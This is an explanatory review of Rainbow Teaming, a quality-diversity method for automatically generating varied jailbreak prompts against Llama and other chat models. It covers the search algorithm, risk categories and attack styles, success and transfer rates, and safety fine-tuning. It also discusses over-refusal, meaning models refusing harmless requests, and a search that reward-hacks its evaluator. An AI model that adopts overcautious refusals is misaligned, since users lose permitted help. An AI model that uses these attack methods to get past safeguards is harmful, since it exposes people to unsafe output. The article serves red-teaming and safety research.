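# Rainbow Teaming on Llama models: results, extensions and reception

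## How does Rainbow Teaming search for prompts that make a model fail?

Rainbow Teaming is an automated method for finding many different prompts that make a large language model give harmful or wrong answers. Twelve researchers at Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford introduced it in 2024 and tested it mainly on Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models. The method is a form of red teaming, which means testing a model with inputs written to make it misbehave, called adversarial prompts. Developers can use the results to learn where the model is weak and train it to do better.

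Red teaming by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one model write large numbers of test prompts for another. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) object that the more often these attacks work, the more alike they tend to be. PAIR and TAP, two methods from 2023, use a model to rewrite an attack repeatedly until it works. But they pursue one harmful goal at a time, and a person has to write each goal, so the human work grows with the number of prompts. Other methods need access to the tested model's weights or use only one style of attack.

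A model can resist one kind of attack and fail on another, so a narrow set of attacks is of little use for diagnosing its weaknesses or as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore made variety an explicit goal of the search, alongside success.

### From football to prompts

The idea comes from work on game-playing agents. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of three equal contributors to Rainbow Teaming, had earlier worked with four colleagues on MADRID, a search for weaknesses in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), his doctoral thesis at University College London, describes both projects. They tested MADRID on TiZero, a program that plays full eleven-a-side matches in a football simulator. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and looked in each cell for a starting position from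 which TiZero did badly compared with another football program. It measured this by "regret", which is the other program's result against TiZero minus TiZero's result against itself. In about 90% of the positions it found, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero, which passed to offside teammates and sometimes shot into its own goal.

Rainbow Teaming keeps the grid and fills it with prompts. The first version of the paper came out in February 2024, and its safety tests covered only Llama 2-chat. Samvelyan and colleagues gave a talk on it at an ICLR 2024 workshop on secure and trustworthy language models, and added Llama 3 in a revision that July. The final version appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, where they presented it as a poster on 11 December. Samvelyan has since left Meta. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, gives his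 affiliation as Google DeepMind on its page *Mikayel Samvelyan*.

### The algorithm underneath

Both projects are based on MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity search, meaning that it returns a collection of good solutions that differ from one another, whereas most optimisation methods return only the best solution they can find.

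MAP-Elites needs two functions. A fitness function f scores how good each solution x is. A descriptor function d gives x a position z in a space of features that the researcher cares about, such as the length of a prompt or its subject. For every z, the goal is to find the solution with the highest f(x) among those for which d(x) = z. In practice, MAP-Elites divides the feature space into a grid, called the archive, and keeps one solution per cell. It fills part of the grid with random solutions, then repeatedly picks a solution from the archive at random, changes it a little, and measures the fitness and descriptor of the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or holds a solution with lower fitness.

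Each solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a mediocre solution can survive where nothing better exists yet. A small change to it may later produce an excellent solution for another cell. Samvelyan and colleagues call such solutions stepping stones. They expected adversarial prompts to work this way too, since a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only modest changes to work for cybercrime.

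### One iteration, step by step

Rainbow Teaming uses language models in three main roles. The Target is the model under test, the Mutator rewrites prompts, and the Judge compares the Target's responses. A descriptor is a combination of categories that defines one cell, such as one risk category with one attack style.

1. The program picks a parent prompt from the archive, with every stored prompt equally likely. Separately, it picks the descriptor of the cell that it will try to improve.
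2. The Mutator rewrites the parent once for each feature. With two features it first moves the prompt to the new risk category, say, and then recasts the result in the new attack style.
3. The program compares the candidate with its parent by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that comes from machine translation. It drops candidates that are too similar, with the threshold at 0.6.
4. The Target responds to the candidate. If the chosen cell is empty, the candidate goes straight in.
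5. If the cell already holds a prompt, the Judge reads the Target's response to each of the two prompts and picks the worse response. It does this four times, twice in each order, because language models that act as judges can favour a response for its position. The majority decides.
6. If the candidate wins, it replaces the old prompt. Otherwise the program discards it.

In the first two steps, Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell and then has the Mutator produce a prompt to fit it, whereas MAP-Elites makes a new solution first and then measures which cell it belongs in. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for the change: a classifier that sorted prompts into cells would make mistakes, a Mutator without a target might miss whole categories, and choosing the cell in advance lets the search focus on cells that still lack a good prompt.

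A cell's label records what the Mutator was asked to write, and no later step checks that it did so. In the safety experiments, the Judge compares only the two responses and picks the one that is more harmful in general, so a candidate prompt that belongs in another category can still replace the cell's current prompt.

The preference for weak cells also raises a small puzzle. For this purpose alone, the program keeps a fitness score for every cell, which in the safety experiments is the probability that the Target's response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The text of the paper describes a bias towards cells with low fitness. In the pseudocode, however, the chance of choosing cell z is

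p(z) ∝ e^(F[z]/t)

where F[z] is the cell's fitness and t is a "temperature", which the authors set to 0.1. Take two cells with fitness 0.9 and 0.1. Under this formula the program would choose the stronger cell about 3,000 times as often as the weaker one, the reverse of what the authors describe. A minus sign in the exponent would put it right. A misprint is the likeliest explanation, since a comment beside the formula also speaks of low-fitness cells. But the formula has the same sign in the NeurIPS version and in Samvelyan's thesis, and without the code an outsider cannot check which one the program used.

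### A harmless example: trivia questions

In the question-answering experiment, an adversarial prompt was a trivia question that the Target got wrong. The Target was Llama 2-chat 7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). To tell wrong answers from right ones, Samvelyan and colleagues added an Oracle, the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model, which also answered every question.

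The archive divides questions by topic (ten topics), question word (who, what, when or where) and length (ten bands from 24 to 96 characters). That makes 400 cells, although the paper's table of settings lists the archive size as 100, a figure probably carried over from the safety experiments. The search started with 256 questions from TriviaQA, a public dataset, and ran for 1,000 iterations.

Suppose the program picks a question about who discovered some chemical element as the parent, and the cell for arts and entertainment, "what", and 52 to 60 characters as the destination. The Mutator changes the topic, then the question word, then the length. The authors report a question from their runs that would fit this cell. It asks for the name of the ship in the novel *Moby-Dick*. The Target answered "USS Enterprise", and the Oracle correctly answered "Pequod".

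The Judge then checks whether the question asks for an objective fact and whether the Oracle answered it better than the Target. If both hold, the question enters the archive with a fitness of 1. If not, the program keeps the question only if its cell is empty, with a fitness of 0.1, because even a failed question may serve as a stepping stone. This comparison between the Oracle and the Target is close to the regret of the football project, with the Oracle in place of the rival football program.

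No step compares the answers with a reference answer, so a fitness of 1 means that the Judge preferred the larger Oracle model's answer to the smaller Target model's. This will usually give the same result as checking against a reference, but not always. Another question from the paper asks where someone first proposed a famous equation for the strength of gravity. The Target answered "Galileo", which is a person, and the Oracle answered "Cambridge", which is imprecise at best, yet the question scored 1. The set-up also tends to miss questions that both models get wrong, which may include some of the most interesting ones.

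To test whether building on archived questions matters, Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with a version that ignored the archive and wrote every question from scratch. They ran each version three times.

| | Rainbow Teaming | Questions from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Coverage (share of cells filled) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

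Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set resemble one another. Every stored question has a fitness of either 1 or 0.1, so a mean of 0.91 over the filled cells implies that about 90% of them held a question the Target failed, compared with about 77% for the version without stepping stones. The runs varied by only 0.01 or 0.02 on each measure, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The from-scratch version did worst on short questions and left many of those cells empty.

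Reusing old prompts helps, but writing them from scratch achieves most of the same result on this task. The safety experiments included the same comparison, plus a version that reused old prompts only within their own cells. The full method beat both alternatives, which suggests that moving prompts across categories helps beyond reuse alone.

### The safety archive

For safety, the archive has two features, risk category and attack style. Each has ten values, which gives 100 cells. The risk categories are terrorism, violence and hate, criminal planning, fraud and scams, cybercrime, illegal weapons, controlled substances, sexual content, discrimination and self-harm. They extend Llama Guard's list of risks. The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects.

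An instruction-tuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters served as the Mutator, and another as the Judge. In the February version, the search started from prompts in a public Anthropic dataset. The later version needs no dataset because the Mutator writes the starting prompts itself, first by risk category and then by attack style. People no longer have to write each harmful request, but they still chose the categories and wrote a separate set of worked examples for each attack style to show the Mutator what to do.

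The usual measure of success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts in the final archive that draw a response an evaluator judges unsafe. The ASR was above 90% for the Llama models. Two tests of the design show why ASR alone is not enough.

In one of them, Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the similarity filter from step 3, which normally discards about 24% of candidates. The ASR, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the evaluator, rose from 92% to 99%. Judged by ASR alone, the unfiltered search would look better, but its prompts were much more repetitive. Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and the archive became about twice as compressible by an ordinary file-compression program. Without the filter, the search finds a prompt that works almost everywhere and copies it from cell to cell with small changes. Because the categories overlap, a near-copy can pass in many of them.

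The filter is fairly weak because it compares each candidate only with its parent, so two children of the same parent can still resemble each other. The evidence that it works is a large drop in similarity across the whole archive.

The other test replaced the Judge with a simpler rule, under which a candidate takes the cell if Llama Guard gives its response a higher probability of being unsafe. On Llama 2-chat 7B, this version had a higher ASR than the normal method according to Llama Guard, but a lower one according to GPT-4. The search had optimized for whatever Llama Guard marks as unsafe, including responses that GPT-4 did not find as bad, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers also read the prompts from this version and found them to be of lower quality.

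A fixed scale can also stall the search. Llama Guard's probability cannot exceed 1, and once most cells had come close to that, almost no candidate could beat the existing prompt and the archive stopped changing. A comparison between two responses has no maximum score, and the version with the Judge kept replacing prompts after the archive was full of successful ones.

This is decent evidence for using comparisons, with some limits. Continued replacement does not by itself show that the prompts are improving, since the Judge is also a language model and the search could exploit its preferences in the same way. The higher ASR measured by GPT-4 is better evidence for the Judge, because GPT-4 was not used in the search. This test used a different set of starting prompts, slightly different instructions for the Mutator and two renamed risk categories, so its numbers are not directly comparable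 with those elsewhere in the paper.

### Cost and limits

Each iteration in the safety experiments makes seven calls to a language model: two to the Mutator, one to the Target and four to the Judge. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore makes 14,000 calls, each handling a batch of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues give the batch size as 16 for most experiments in one place and as 32 for the safety experiments in another, so a run produces either 32,000 or 64,000 candidate prompts, or several hundred for every cell in the grid. A run typically took about two days on a cluster of A100 processors. The team had access to between 128 and 256 of these processors during the project. More than half of the calls go to the Judge, and the team expects runs to need less compute if a better model can judge reliably in one call.

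The authors also note that the search can only find new prompts within the types of attack that people listed, because the features and categories are fixed before it begins. They add that the grid limits a finished safety archive to 100 prompts. A developer who wants more can add categories, store several prompts per cell, or collect the prompts that the archive held earlier in the run, which they think could increase the yield about tenfold.

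Because the method searches the whole grid, it is also poorly suited to finding one particular harmful output. The authors consider this and the high cost a partial safeguard against misuse. To make misuse harder, they also withheld the code, the data and the Mutator's instructions. In their NeurIPS checklist, they nevertheless call reproduction straightforward for researchers with sufficient resources. That seems optimistic, since anyone repeating the work must write new instructions for the Mutator, including examples for all ten attack styles, and cannot know how much the original results depended on the withheld instructions.

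## How often did the attacks succeed on Llama models, and did they work on others?

In the main safety experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small chat models. Each run lasted 2,000 iterations and produced an archive of 100 prompts. The prompts' success rate, as scored by GPT-4, was about 92% for both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. It was 98% for both Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with weaker safeguards. The team also attacked the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2-chat, and the success rate was at least 90% for each. All these models came out in 2023 or early 2024, so the percentages describe only that generation.

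Larger models were no safer by this measure, but every result was above 90%, which left little room for a difference to show.

Of the two evaluators, GPT-4 checks whether a text contains anything offensive, harmful, illegal or inappropriate on the ten risk topics, while Llama Guard counts a success only if the response violates the particular risk category of the prompt's cell. Llama Guard still gave an ASR of 95% on Llama 2-chat 7B, so most of the responses apparently matched the risk category, even though the search never checks this. Neither evaluator checks the attack style.

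The ranking of the models is less certain than the overall attack success rate (ASR). When the team later retested each model on its own prompts and scored the responses with Llama Guard, the ASR was 96% for Mistral, 95% for Llama 2, 93% for Vicuna and 90% for Llama 3. By that measure, Vicuna was slightly more resistant than Llama 2.

### A success rate after hundreds of attempts

An ASR of 92% means that 92% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded, not 92% of all the attacks tried. Each archived prompt was selected over many other candidates for its cell. Even at the lower estimate of 32,000 candidates per run, about 240 per cell pass the similarity filter.

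Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for the simplest case. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 240, this is about 91%. So a model that gave an unsafe response to only one candidate in a hundred could still have an ASR near the reported one, provided the Judge recognised each success and kept it. In the real search, each prompt builds on earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent, and the paper does not report how often candidates succeeded. The calculation shows only that a high final ASR is weak evidence of how likely a typical attempt is to succeed.

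Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to make Llama 2 comply. Nguyen and colleagues sent it 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without a jailbreak (an attack meant to get round a model's safeguards) and at a common setting for randomness. Half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to an evaluator that grades how specific and convincing a response is. None of them had succeeded without a jailbreak in the same study's main benchmark. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something similar with 160 unaltered prompts from another benchmark. At a much higher level of randomness, Llama 2-chat 7B gave at least one response that counted as a success for 83% of the prompts within 50 tries. Many of those prompts were not really harmful, as they point out, so the 83% overstates the danger. They recommend that anyone proposing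 a new attack show that it beats plain repetition.

Samvelyan and colleagues did not run that exact test, but their from-scratch baseline comes close because it makes many attempts at each cell without learning from any of them. Rainbow Teaming's higher ASR therefore suggests that its success doesn't come only from repeated attempts. The team made this comparison only on Llama 2-chat 7B.

### The effect of a safety prompt

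In the main experiment the models had no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a developer puts before the user's message. Meta originally released Llama 2 with one that told the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Meta later withdrew this prompt because the model refused too many harmless requests. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B with the original prompt and with a shorter version that asked only for helpfulness.

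| System prompt | ASR (GPT-4) | ASR (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Helpfulness only | 82% | 93% |
| Old safety prompt | 51% | 74% |

A one-paragraph safety prompt nearly halved the ASR, as judged by GPT-4. But when *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) used the same prompt, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of harmless requests. A model can resist attacks by refusing almost everything that sounds risky, so an ASR means little without a measure of false refusals.

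The gap between the evaluators' results also grows as the model becomes more cautious, from 3 percentage points with no system prompt to 23 with the safety prompt. This may be because a cautious model gives more half-refusals, which are harder to classify, but the paper does not examine this.

### Do people agree with the evaluators?

Four of the authors labelled 100 responses by hand, using Llama Guard's definitions of harm. The responses came from archives for the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat, some with the old safety prompt and some without. The labellers did not know the mix of archives or the automated evaluators' verdicts. On average they found 70% of the responses unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. Two human labellers agreed with each other 83% of the time, while humans agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78%.

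On their project page, Samvelyan and colleagues say these experiments validate the evaluators. The results partly support this. GPT-4 marked slightly fewer responses unsafe than the human labellers did, so there is no sign that it inflated the results. But raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are, because two people who each marked 70% of responses unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. Calculated from the averages, it is about 0.6 between humans, 0.56 between humans and GPT-4, and 0.44 between humans and Llama Guard. The labellers had also helped develop the method, and 100 responses are too few to establish a difference of a few percentage points.

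Later work on the same two Llama models shows that such differences can depend on the evaluator. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight evaluators judge the same responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. For an attack that adds optimised strings of characters to a request, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator's results made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while another's made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). When one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand, the rates were similar, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. All eight evaluators recorded a far higher ASR for a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model.

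The choice of evaluator can therefore determine the result of a close comparison between models, but a very large effect usually remains when the evaluator changes. Nguyen and colleagues found one exception when they tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its ASR was 96% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the content. Many responses had only translated the request back into English. The human labels for Rainbow Teaming make an error of that size less likely. The 92% probably reflects a real weakness in the Llama models, but the gap between 92% and 98% may not mean much.

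### Success on prescribed requests

In the main experiment, the search could choose both what to ask for and how to ask. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried the method on requests chosen by other people, using JailbreakBench, which lists 100 harmful behaviours, such as writing a particular kind of fraudulent message, with ten in each of ten categories. They combined each behaviour with each of their ten attack styles to get 1,000 prompts. They drew four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

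For comparison they ran PAIR, which is built for stated goals of this kind, with the same model writing the prompts.

| | PAIR with the same Mutator | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by the JailbreakBench classifier | 1 prompt, 1 behaviour | 8 prompts, 7 behaviours |
| Successes by Llama Guard | 14 prompts, 11 behaviours | 66 prompts, 41 behaviours |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

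Rainbow Teaming did better in every row, but the result depends heavily on the classifier. It succeeded on 7% of the behaviours according to one classifier and 41% according to the other. Of the 1,000 prompts, 0.8% or 6.6% succeeded, far below 92%.

The two rows may come from the same model. In the first version of JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the classifier, with their own instructions. They later replaced it with Llama 3 70B. Samvelyan and colleagues say only that they used the benchmark's classifier. If they meant the first one, Llama Guard produced both counts, and the difference between 8 and 66 is due only to its instructions.

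The same method can have an ASR above 90% in one experiment and below 7% in another because the archive experiment tests whether some unsafe response exists in each part of the grid, while JailbreakBench tests whether an attacker can get a particular one. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten requests in every risk category, however the user phrases them. A search that can use any request in a category will eventually find one the model doesn't refuse, and could fill its whole archive with successes. On a fixed list of requests drawn evenly from the same categories, it could succeed on only 10%. The standard for success also differs, since an evaluator in the main experiment only had to judge a response unsafe, whereas the later JailbreakBench classifier requires specific details that answer the original request.

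The first question is more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, while the second matters more to someone worried about a user with a specific harmful plan. Llama 2 was a fairly hard target by that second measure. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, reports success on 4% of the JailbreakBench behaviours for Llama 2 and 88% for Vicuna.

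The comparison with PAIR also has weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues also quote a figure of four behaviours for the original PAIR, taken from the first version of the benchmark. Chao and colleagues had obtained it with the old safety prompt and one response per prompt, so it is not comparable with a best-of-four result. The version of PAIR with the same Mutator is a better comparison, but it generated only 2,000 prompts in all, while Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 remained after a search that presumably generated many more. The test supports the claim that Rainbow Teaming finds more varied attacks, but it does not show which method would find more with the same amount of computation.

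### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity experiment shows more clearly what happens when a search optimizes for its own evaluator. A prompt counted as adversarial if it made the model help with a cyberattack or write insecure code. The archive covered ten attack tactics, from a catalogue by the American non-profit MITRE, and ten bands of prompt length. The search started from 16 examples and ran for only 200 iterations.

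The team judged the responses with a procedure from *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a Meta benchmark whose first author, Manish Bhatt, also worked on Rainbow Teaming. Llama 2-chat 70B analyses a response, then CodeLlama 34B, a version of Llama 2 for programming, decides whether it is malicious. The team used this procedure both to guide the search and to measure the result.

| Target | Automated judge | Human experts |
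|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The automated scores come from three runs and the human scores from one. On average, the experts accepted 86.5% of the responses the judge had called malicious. The judge did better in its original setting, where 94% of the responses it flagged were malicious, according to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. A drop like this is expected when a search keeps whatever the judge approves, including its mistakes, although the two groups of human reviewers may also have applied different standards. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that the original release reported no statistic for agreement between raters.

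The two models that also served as judges have the lowest human scores, possibly because they labelled their own responses malicious too often. But they are also the two larger models, which could also explain the scores, and four results are too few to tell. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better evaluation for cybersecurity. Still, even the human scores are high, so the experiment shows that these models would help with many kinds of request they should have refused.

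### Do the prompts work on other models?

An attack that works on several models is more worrying, and more useful for testing, than one that depends on a quirk of a single model. To measure transfer, Samvelyan and colleagues took the prompts from three finished archives for each of the four original models and tried them on the other three models and on GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each prompt again had four attempts, and it counted as successful if Llama Guard judged at least one response unsafe.

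| Prompts found against | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | (95%) | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | (90%) | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | (96%) | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | (93%) | 41% |

The figures in brackets are for the original targets and average 93.5%. The other sixteen average 46%. The ratio is 0.49, so the authors say that the ASR on a new model is on average half of the original. Few individual results are close to that average, however. Prompts found against Llama 3 had a mean ASR of 65% on other models, and those found against Mistral only 22%.

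Prompts transfer much better from a well-defended model to a weakly defended one than the other way round. Those that succeeded against Llama 2 worked on Mistral 64% of the time, while only 1% of those that succeeded against Mistral worked on Llama 2. Weak prompts are enough against an easy target, so a search against one need not find stronger ones. Whether the models are related seems to matter less. Vicuna is built on Llama 2, yet prompts that succeeded against Vicuna worked on Llama 2 only 3% of the time and on the unrelated Mistral 93% of the time. Transfer was 57% from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and 36% in the other direction.

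PAIR shows the same pattern. Chao and colleagues found that 71% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 also worked on Vicuna, but only 2% worked on Llama 2. These percentages are not comparable with those for Rainbow Teaming, because PAIR had to meet fixed goals.

Scoring the best of four responses makes all these numbers higher than a single attempt would. Samvelyan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that real users can ask again. For the 57% transfer rate from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the single-attempt rate should lie between about 19% and 57%. It would be 57% if each prompt either always worked or never did, and 1 − (1 − 0.57)^(1/4), or about 19%, if all the prompts were equally likely to work and the four responses were independent.

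The attacks may also have transferred well to Mistral and Vicuna partly because those models readily answer harmful requests in any form. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a content-grading evaluator counted 24% of Vicuna's responses to plain harmful requests, with no attack applied, as successful, and none of Llama 2's. The transfer experiment has no such baseline, so its results do not show how much of the success came from the prompts and how much from the models' weak defenses.

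The results for GPT-4o are more striking because the search never had access to it. Two thirds of the Llama 3 prompts and nearly half of the Llama 2 prompts drew at least one unsafe response from GPT-4o. Samvelyan and colleagues infer that there is no significant difference between open and closed models, but they tested too few closed models to conclude that, since GPT-4o was the only one. The results support a narrower conclusion, that in 2024 someone could develop attacks on a freely available Llama model and expect many of them to work on a leading commercial one.

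## Did training on the prompts make Llama safer without making it less useful?

Developers can also use an archive of successful attacks as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues tried this with 15 archives, totaling 1,500 prompts, from searches against Llama 2-chat 7B. They set three archives aside for testing and used the other twelve for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with desired responses. The desired responses were all refusals, which Llama 2-chat 70B wrote under the team's instructions.

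Before training, 92% of the 300 held-out prompts succeeded according to GPT-4, and 95% according to Llama Guard. Afterwards the figures were 0.3% and 0.7%, or about one and two prompts.

This was a fairly easy test, though, because the held-out prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, with the same target model and Mutator. Every archive also has the same 100 cells, so for each held-out prompt, the model had already trained on twelve others meant for the same combination of risk category and attack style.

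The team also tested the model with PAIR, whose attack success rate on the JailbreakBench behaviours fell from 14% to 0%. That is better evidence that the training carried over to other attacks, but the starting rate was low. The 14% probably comes from dividing the 14 PAIR prompts that succeeded in the earlier comparison by 100 behaviours, though those prompts covered only 11 behaviours. It is also unclear from the paper whether the team ran PAIR again on the retrained model or only reused the old prompts.

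### Attacking the retrained model again

All the held-out prompts were attacks on the old model. A real attacker could look for prompts that still work on the new one, so repeating the whole search with the retrained model as the Target is a harder test. Samvelyan and colleagues did this, and after 2,000 iterations the attack success rate was 39%, compared with 92% before training.

This is an improvement, but the ASR is far above the 0.3% on the held-out prompts. In about two fifths of the cells, the search could still find a prompt that drew an unsafe response. The old safety prompt had brought the ASR down to 51% without any training.

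The repeated search also used the same categories and the same kind of Mutator, so an attacker with other methods might do better than 39%. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this in *Stable-GFlowNet*. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to refuse 1,024 prompts from their own Rainbow Teaming runs, along with prompts from two public datasets, then tested it against several attack methods. Two of these use a GFlowNet, which trains the attacking model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to how harmful the resulting response is, so it doesn't settle on a single best attack.

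| Attack method | ASR before training | ASR after training on Rainbow Teaming prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 2% |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 64% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 83% |

Training in the other direction worked much better. After the model was trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts, Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid. Its attacks cannot leave the grid, so they fail against a model trained to resist similar topics or styles. The same limit may explain why training on Rainbow Teaming's attacks gave so little protection against the other methods.

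They were comparing Rainbow Teaming with their own method, on a model far smaller than Llama 2, and the GFlowNet result varied widely between trials. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about Llama, but they suggest that Samvelyan and colleagues' 39% is closer to a lower bound on the remaining weakness than to an upper bound.

### What the usefulness tests could miss

Samvelyan and colleagues also checked whether the training had made Llama less useful.

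| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Reward-model score for helpfulness | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| Reward-model score for safety | 0.883 | 0.897 |

The team used Meta's reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer, to score Llama's responses to two public Anthropic datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They conclude that the training did not harm general capabilities. Helpfulness dropped slightly, which they attribute to training only on adversarial prompts. They think mixing in ordinary helpful examples would probably remove the drop, but did not try this.

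These results rule out broad damage, because a model that could no longer do arithmetic or that refused most requests would have scored much lower. The very low learning rate may have helped to preserve the model's abilities, although the list of settings omits the number of passes through the data.

The tests are much less able to detect false refusals. An overcautious model may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Maths problems rarely sound dangerous, and neither do most exam questions. The helpfulness score is an average, so it can hide a large change on a small class of requests. The safety score, also an average, rose by only 0.014 after training that cut the ASR on held-out prompts by more than 90 percentage points.

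The training could also have made the model refuse harmless requests. All 1,200 training examples paired a prompt with a refusal, and no step of the search checked whether each prompt should be refused. Llama 2 already had this problem, which was why Meta had withdrawn the old safety prompt. A benchmark such as XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, would have tested for these false refusals directly. Samvelyan and colleagues report no such benchmark, so their claim that safety improved without a loss of helpfulness is only partly supported.

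Later results on another model show that general benchmarks can miss the problem. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that train an attacker and a defender together. None is a version of Rainbow Teaming, but all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the comparison includes two tests of false refusal. The team tried its own method, AdvGRPO, with a smaller and a larger attacker.

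| Training method | ASR on HarmBench | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 73.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 82.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 81.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 73.3% |

AdvGame lowered the model's MMLU score by less than 2 points but its XSTest score by more than 14, so a team that ran only MMLU would have seen almost no drop.

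AdvGRPO did much better on XSTest. Its training mixes harmless requests with the attacks and rewards the defender for answering them helpfully, so a defender that refuses everything misses that reward. But the version with the larger attacker refused about 11% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from 1% before training and worse than AdvGame. Two tests of false refusal can rank the same models differently, so a good score on one is not enough to show that a model has stayed useful.

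### How Meta used the method for Llama 3

Meta used Rainbow Teaming in its safety training for Llama 3, but it played a smaller role than in the Llama 2 experiment. Most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors. Meta added synthetic adversarial prompts, which it produced by giving models examples and carefully written instructions, making guided changes to existing prompts, and running search algorithms, including Rainbow Teaming.

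Meta also measured both false refusals and unsafe responses throughout. Its training data included "borderline" prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but have a safe and helpful answer. One of Meta's examples is a harmless question about stealing the spotlight from a friend. The model learned to answer these prompts while it learned to refuse adversarial ones, and Meta used a higher share of borderline prompts in the more difficult risk areas. Meta combined the adversarial and borderline examples with general helpfulness data, and used both again in a later stage that trains the model to prefer better responses over worse ones.

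Meta found it harder to make small models safe without making them overcautious. Its 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B model to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If the same holds for Llama 2, the 7B model in the fine-tuning experiment was more likely to become overcautious than a larger one would have been.

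Meta reports that Llama 3 had competitive rates of unsafe responses and low rates of false refusal, on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot rerun. It gives no separate result for Rainbow Teaming, so these figures don't show how much the method contributed. Meta's use of the method does show that it considered the prompts useful enough for a major model. Meta also included harmless examples in Llama 3's training and measured false refusals directly, neither of which was done in the Llama 2 experiment.

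### Repeated rounds of attack and training

Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between new searches and further training would make a model even more robust, but they ran only one round of training. Other researchers have since tried the idea with attackers that learn.

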